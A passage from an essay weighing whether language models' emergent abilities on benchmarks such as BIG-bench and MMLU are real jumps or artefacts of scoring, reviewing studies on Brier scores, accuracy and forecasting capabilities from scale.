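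The experiment on MMLU is closer to LaMDA's case. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset part of the last layers, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture and 80 seeds, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0 per cent accuracy and a group at 25 per cent or more. The larger model's runs were consistently around chance or better. The smaller model's runs also formed separate clusters when scored by negative log-likelihood, another continuous measure. A statistical test put the chance of seeing such a split at less than 0.1 per cent if there were only one cluster.

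The runs near 0 per cent had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. That failure can't explain LaMDA's jumps, because BIG-bench's multiple-choice scoring compares the listed options and always yields an answer. It might explain some of the jumps on MMLU, which the paper attributes to models learning the format. Du and colleagues' results suggest that learning the format doesn't fully explain their threshold, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start, and the word problems, which have no options, began to improve at the same loss as the exams.

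The more important lesson for LaMDA is that a jump in BIG-bench's curves could be partly due to chance in a particular training run, because the curves show only one model at each size. A continuous metric wouldn't necessarily remove such a jump. Finding out whether chance played a part would require training the largest models many times, which the paper calls prohibitively expensive.

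## Whether a smooth score makes the jump unreal or predictable

Even if LaMDA's Brier scores improve smoothly on every task where the multiple-choice grade jumps, the jump still reflects a change in the models. Both scores come from the same outputs, and a jump in the grade means that the models ranked the correct option first on many more questions. The argument's last premise, that the jump comes from the choice of score and not from the models, is therefore too strong if taken literally.

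The premise makes more sense as one of two weaker claims: that the grade is a poor measure of the ability, or that people could have used the smooth score to predict the jump. Either claim could be true without the other, since an important jump may be easy to predict and a jump in a pointless score may still be a surprise.

### Which score measures the ability

Wei replies that for many tasks only the right answer counts. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he thinks giving credit for closeness is unhelpful and the amount would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* argues for partial credit with a similar sum, saying that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Koyejo told the magazine that one can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the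 second, then the third. These positions are compatible, since a user needs the whole number and a researcher tracking progress learns more from scoring each digit.

Neither argument fully applies to multiple choice, because the Brier score uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options and ignores how close a wrong option is to the right one. If the question asks for the first US president, probability placed on Jackson is penalized as much as the same probability placed on Obama.

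The grade has its own oddity: on a two-option question, a model that gives the correct option 0.51 earns full marks and one that gives it 0.49 earns nothing. Whether that is fair depends on how people use the model:

- If a program always takes the most probable option, the first model is always right on this question and the second is always wrong. The grade describes exactly what the user gets.
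- If the program draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, the models are right 51 and 49 per cent of the time. The user would hardly notice the difference, and the average probability of the correct option is the better measure.
- If someone acts on the probabilities themselves, like a doctor weighing a diagnosis against the risks of treatment, they need those probabilities to be accurate. The Brier score measures that.

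So Wei's reply works for multiple choice in the first case, and much less well in the other two.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) offers some evidence that the scores measure different abilities. It tested 31 models on multiple-choice questions under six marking schemes borrowed from education. In one scheme, the model writes down a probability for each option and receives a Brier score. Switching to this scheme changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary instructions did. Another scheme, which lets a model try again after each wrong answer and gives more credit for fewer attempts, agreed best with users' votes on LLM Arena, a site where people compare models, ahead of both accuracy and the Brier score. Probabilities that a model writes down may differ from the ones an evaluator reads off its outputs, so these results are only a rough guide to LaMDA.

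### Accuracy came first

Defenders of emergence also argue that researchers can't have picked accuracy and exact match to produce jumps, because they picked them before anyone knew how those scores would change with model size. Researchers turned to smooth scores only after the jumps had appeared. With enough candidates, a sceptic can nearly always find a score that turns a known jump into a gentle slope, and the same method would make a gentle slope look like a jump.

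This objection has some force against token edit distance, the partial-credit score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic. It is weaker against the Brier score, because that score dates from 1950 and was one of BIG-bench's metrics before the dispute began. Partial credit on multiple-choice tests is also an old idea. *Check The Scoreboard* traces marks for ruling out wrong options to 1956 and marks for stated confidence to 1965. It mentions test anxiety as one reason schools have been slow to adopt such schemes, but this is not evidence that they measure poorly.

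Still, a natural score can be a convenient choice in hindsight. A fairer test is to choose the Brier score in advance and see whether progress stays gradual on other tasks and models. It did not on MMLU, where Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo both found that performance measured by the Brier score stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose.

### Why both sides can be right

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares emergence to clearing a hurdle, accepts that many jumps disappear under another metric. But he doesn't think all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several correct steps in a row, and one mistake can make the whole attempt fail. Gradual improvement in the steps can therefore produce a jump in how often the whole task is done correctly, as with GPT-3's long sums, and that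 jump is real for anyone who needs the task done.

Barak argues that people often don't know how to split a task into predictable steps, particularly before anything has solved it. They then can't forecast success on the whole task by forecasting the chance of success on each step and multiplying. Even if they could forecast a model's loss exactly, they might not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the training computation could not.

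Barak also gives an example in which a continuous score jumps. He and his colleagues trained networks on parity problems, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The error and the loss both fell abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant positions changed more gradually. Seeing this smooth progress required knowing which weights to look at.

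Barak's point about steps applies to LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks only if answering a single question takes several steps of reasoning. That may be true of a logic puzzle, but probably not of a question that only tests whether the model knows a fact.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Even if the grade were the wrong measure, people would still want to know when it will jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable". Wei agrees that a smooth score would be very significant if it let researchers predict the jump. He says GPT-4's developers could predict its loss on some tests from models that used a thousandth of the computation, but nobody can predict some other behaviours even from models that used half as much.

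A year after the mirage paper, its first author took up this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The paper traces the usual calculation, which converts the correct option's log-probability to a probability, divides that by the total probability of the listed options, and then computes the Brier score and accuracy.

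"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how strongly the result of each scoring step correlated with training computation across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step, the log probability of the correct answer. Converting log probabilities to probabilities doesn't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. After dividing by the total probability of the available answers, only about 40 per cent of questions were still above 0.75. The Brier score did not bring the correlations back up, and accuracy lowered them further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

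The division makes the score harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. In this invented example, the probability of the correct option doubles from each model to the next.

| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Brier score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0 |
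| Large | 0.08 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 1 |

The medium model does worse on every score that involves the other options, because one wrong option gained even more probability than the right one. Real models behave somewhat like this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, presumably because larger models are better at recognising what kind of text belongs in an answer. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether that would work.

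The 2023 paper described the changes under continuous metrics as "smooth, continuous, predictable". But although the Brier score is continuous in the probabilities a model assigns, those probabilities can change erratically with scale.

The 2024 result also has limits. A correlation doesn't measure how well a score can be predicted. If the answer to a question switches once from wrong to right halfway along a range of models, its rank correlation with computation is about 0.87, even though it may have been impossible to predict the switch from the earlier models' results. The correlations also describe single questions, whereas the argument about LaMDA concerns averages over whole tasks. The paper argues that shifts in probability among the wrong options don't average out, because accuracy isn't a linear function of the probabilities. This is a good reason not to calculate a task's accuracy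 from its average probabilities, but it doesn't show that the accuracy itself changes erratically, since ups and downs on unrelated questions will partly cancel.

### A reasoning test in Korean

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, report a result that favours the sceptics. They wrote programs that generate puzzles about Korean dates and zodiac signs, with worked solutions of up to seven steps. Models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level.

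Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the worked solution and identified the step where the answer went wrong. Son and colleagues set aside the five best of the 19 models and fitted a straight line to the rest at each step. The lines predicted the larger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. The last step in the zodiac puzzles is simple division, an unlikely emergent ability, so the researchers suggest that errors had built up over the earlier steps.

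But accumulating errors should make the forecasts a little worse at each step, and these forecasts failed all at once. A simpler reason may be that the smaller models mostly scored near zero on the last step, and extending a line through those scores gives another score near zero. Each set also has only 50 puzzles. The study suggests that progress was visible in earlier steps of the solutions, but it didn't use that progress to forecast the final score, which is the one that jumped.

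### Forecasting accuracy from smooth scores

Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict multiple-choice accuracy. Some now exists. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion. The small models took about 1 per cent of the computation of the two large ones. The forecast had two stages. The first predicted the loss on the correct answer from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

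L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where the other letters are constants fitted to the small models. The second turned the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts were within about 2 percentage points for both large models. On ARC Challenge they were 10 to 11 points too low.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a cross-entropy that takes the wrong options into account, which should help if those options are the reason accuracy is hard to predict. It did help on some benchmarks, but the error on MMLU for the smaller target rose from 0.6 to 9 points, partly because tiny differences in this score correspond to large differences in accuracy. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, a cross-entropy of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83 per cent accuracy. This looks like the case where most questions sit near the tipping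 point, so accuracy can jump while a continuous score barely moves. A smooth curve is little help there, because a small error in forecasting it becomes a large error in accuracy. PIQA may exaggerate the effect, since the researchers divided each option's loss by its length, which brings the options' probabilities closer together.

These forecasts also didn't cover the hardest case, in which the prompt lists the options and the model has to pick a letter. The models instead scored each answer's text without seeing the list. Small models guess when they have to pick a letter. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at chance early in training, then rose rapidly at about 70,000 steps on every benchmark. The 13-billion-parameter model's did the same at about 20,000 steps. The small models' results were no use for predicting either rise. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast the final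 MMLU accuracy in this format to within half a point, but only by using the large models' own results from after the jump. BIG-bench lists the options but scores their full text, so it's hard to say which result is the better guide to LaMDA.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the Brier score, log-probability and loss all track accuracy closely across their models, with an R² above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). The relationship may therefore be close across whole benchmarks even if it is erratic on single questions. But forecasts that predicted log-likelihood first, and then accuracy from it, missed by 6 to 7 per cent on average, against 2 per cent for a curve that predicted accuracy directly from computation, apparently because the errors of the two stages compound.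 Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse, with direct forecasts missing by more than 30 points, though they fitted seven constants to only 16 finished models.

When fitting the direct curve, Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy. They also say that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which differs from task to task. A developer can use their method to forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but someone looking at LaMDA's smaller models would have needed to know when it would appear.

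Benchmarks that behave this well may also be a minority. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed pretraining loss in a simple, predictable way on only 18. On the others it jumped, got worse, changed direction, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify. A task's pattern could also change between studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices, among other differences. A score tailored to the task might predict performance better than pretraining loss, which is very general.

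Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, built scores of that kind. They fed a model an expert's written solution and recorded, at each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how confident it was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the crucial steps of the solution highly. In forecasts over an 18-fold range of training computation, using these scores roughly halved the error of existing methods.

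Their work also bears on the charge that smooth scores are chosen in hindsight. They defined 80 such scores and found that no single one was best for every task. They then learned a weighting of the scores on four reasoning benchmarks and tested it on two others, repeating this for every possible split. On the held-out benchmarks, the weighted score's ranking of 18 models had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. They chose this smooth score before looking at the results it had to predict, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to LaMDA's jumps after those were known. But ranking existing models is easier than predicting when a future one will score above chance. The halved error is also an average over the accuracy curve, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict when a jump happens.
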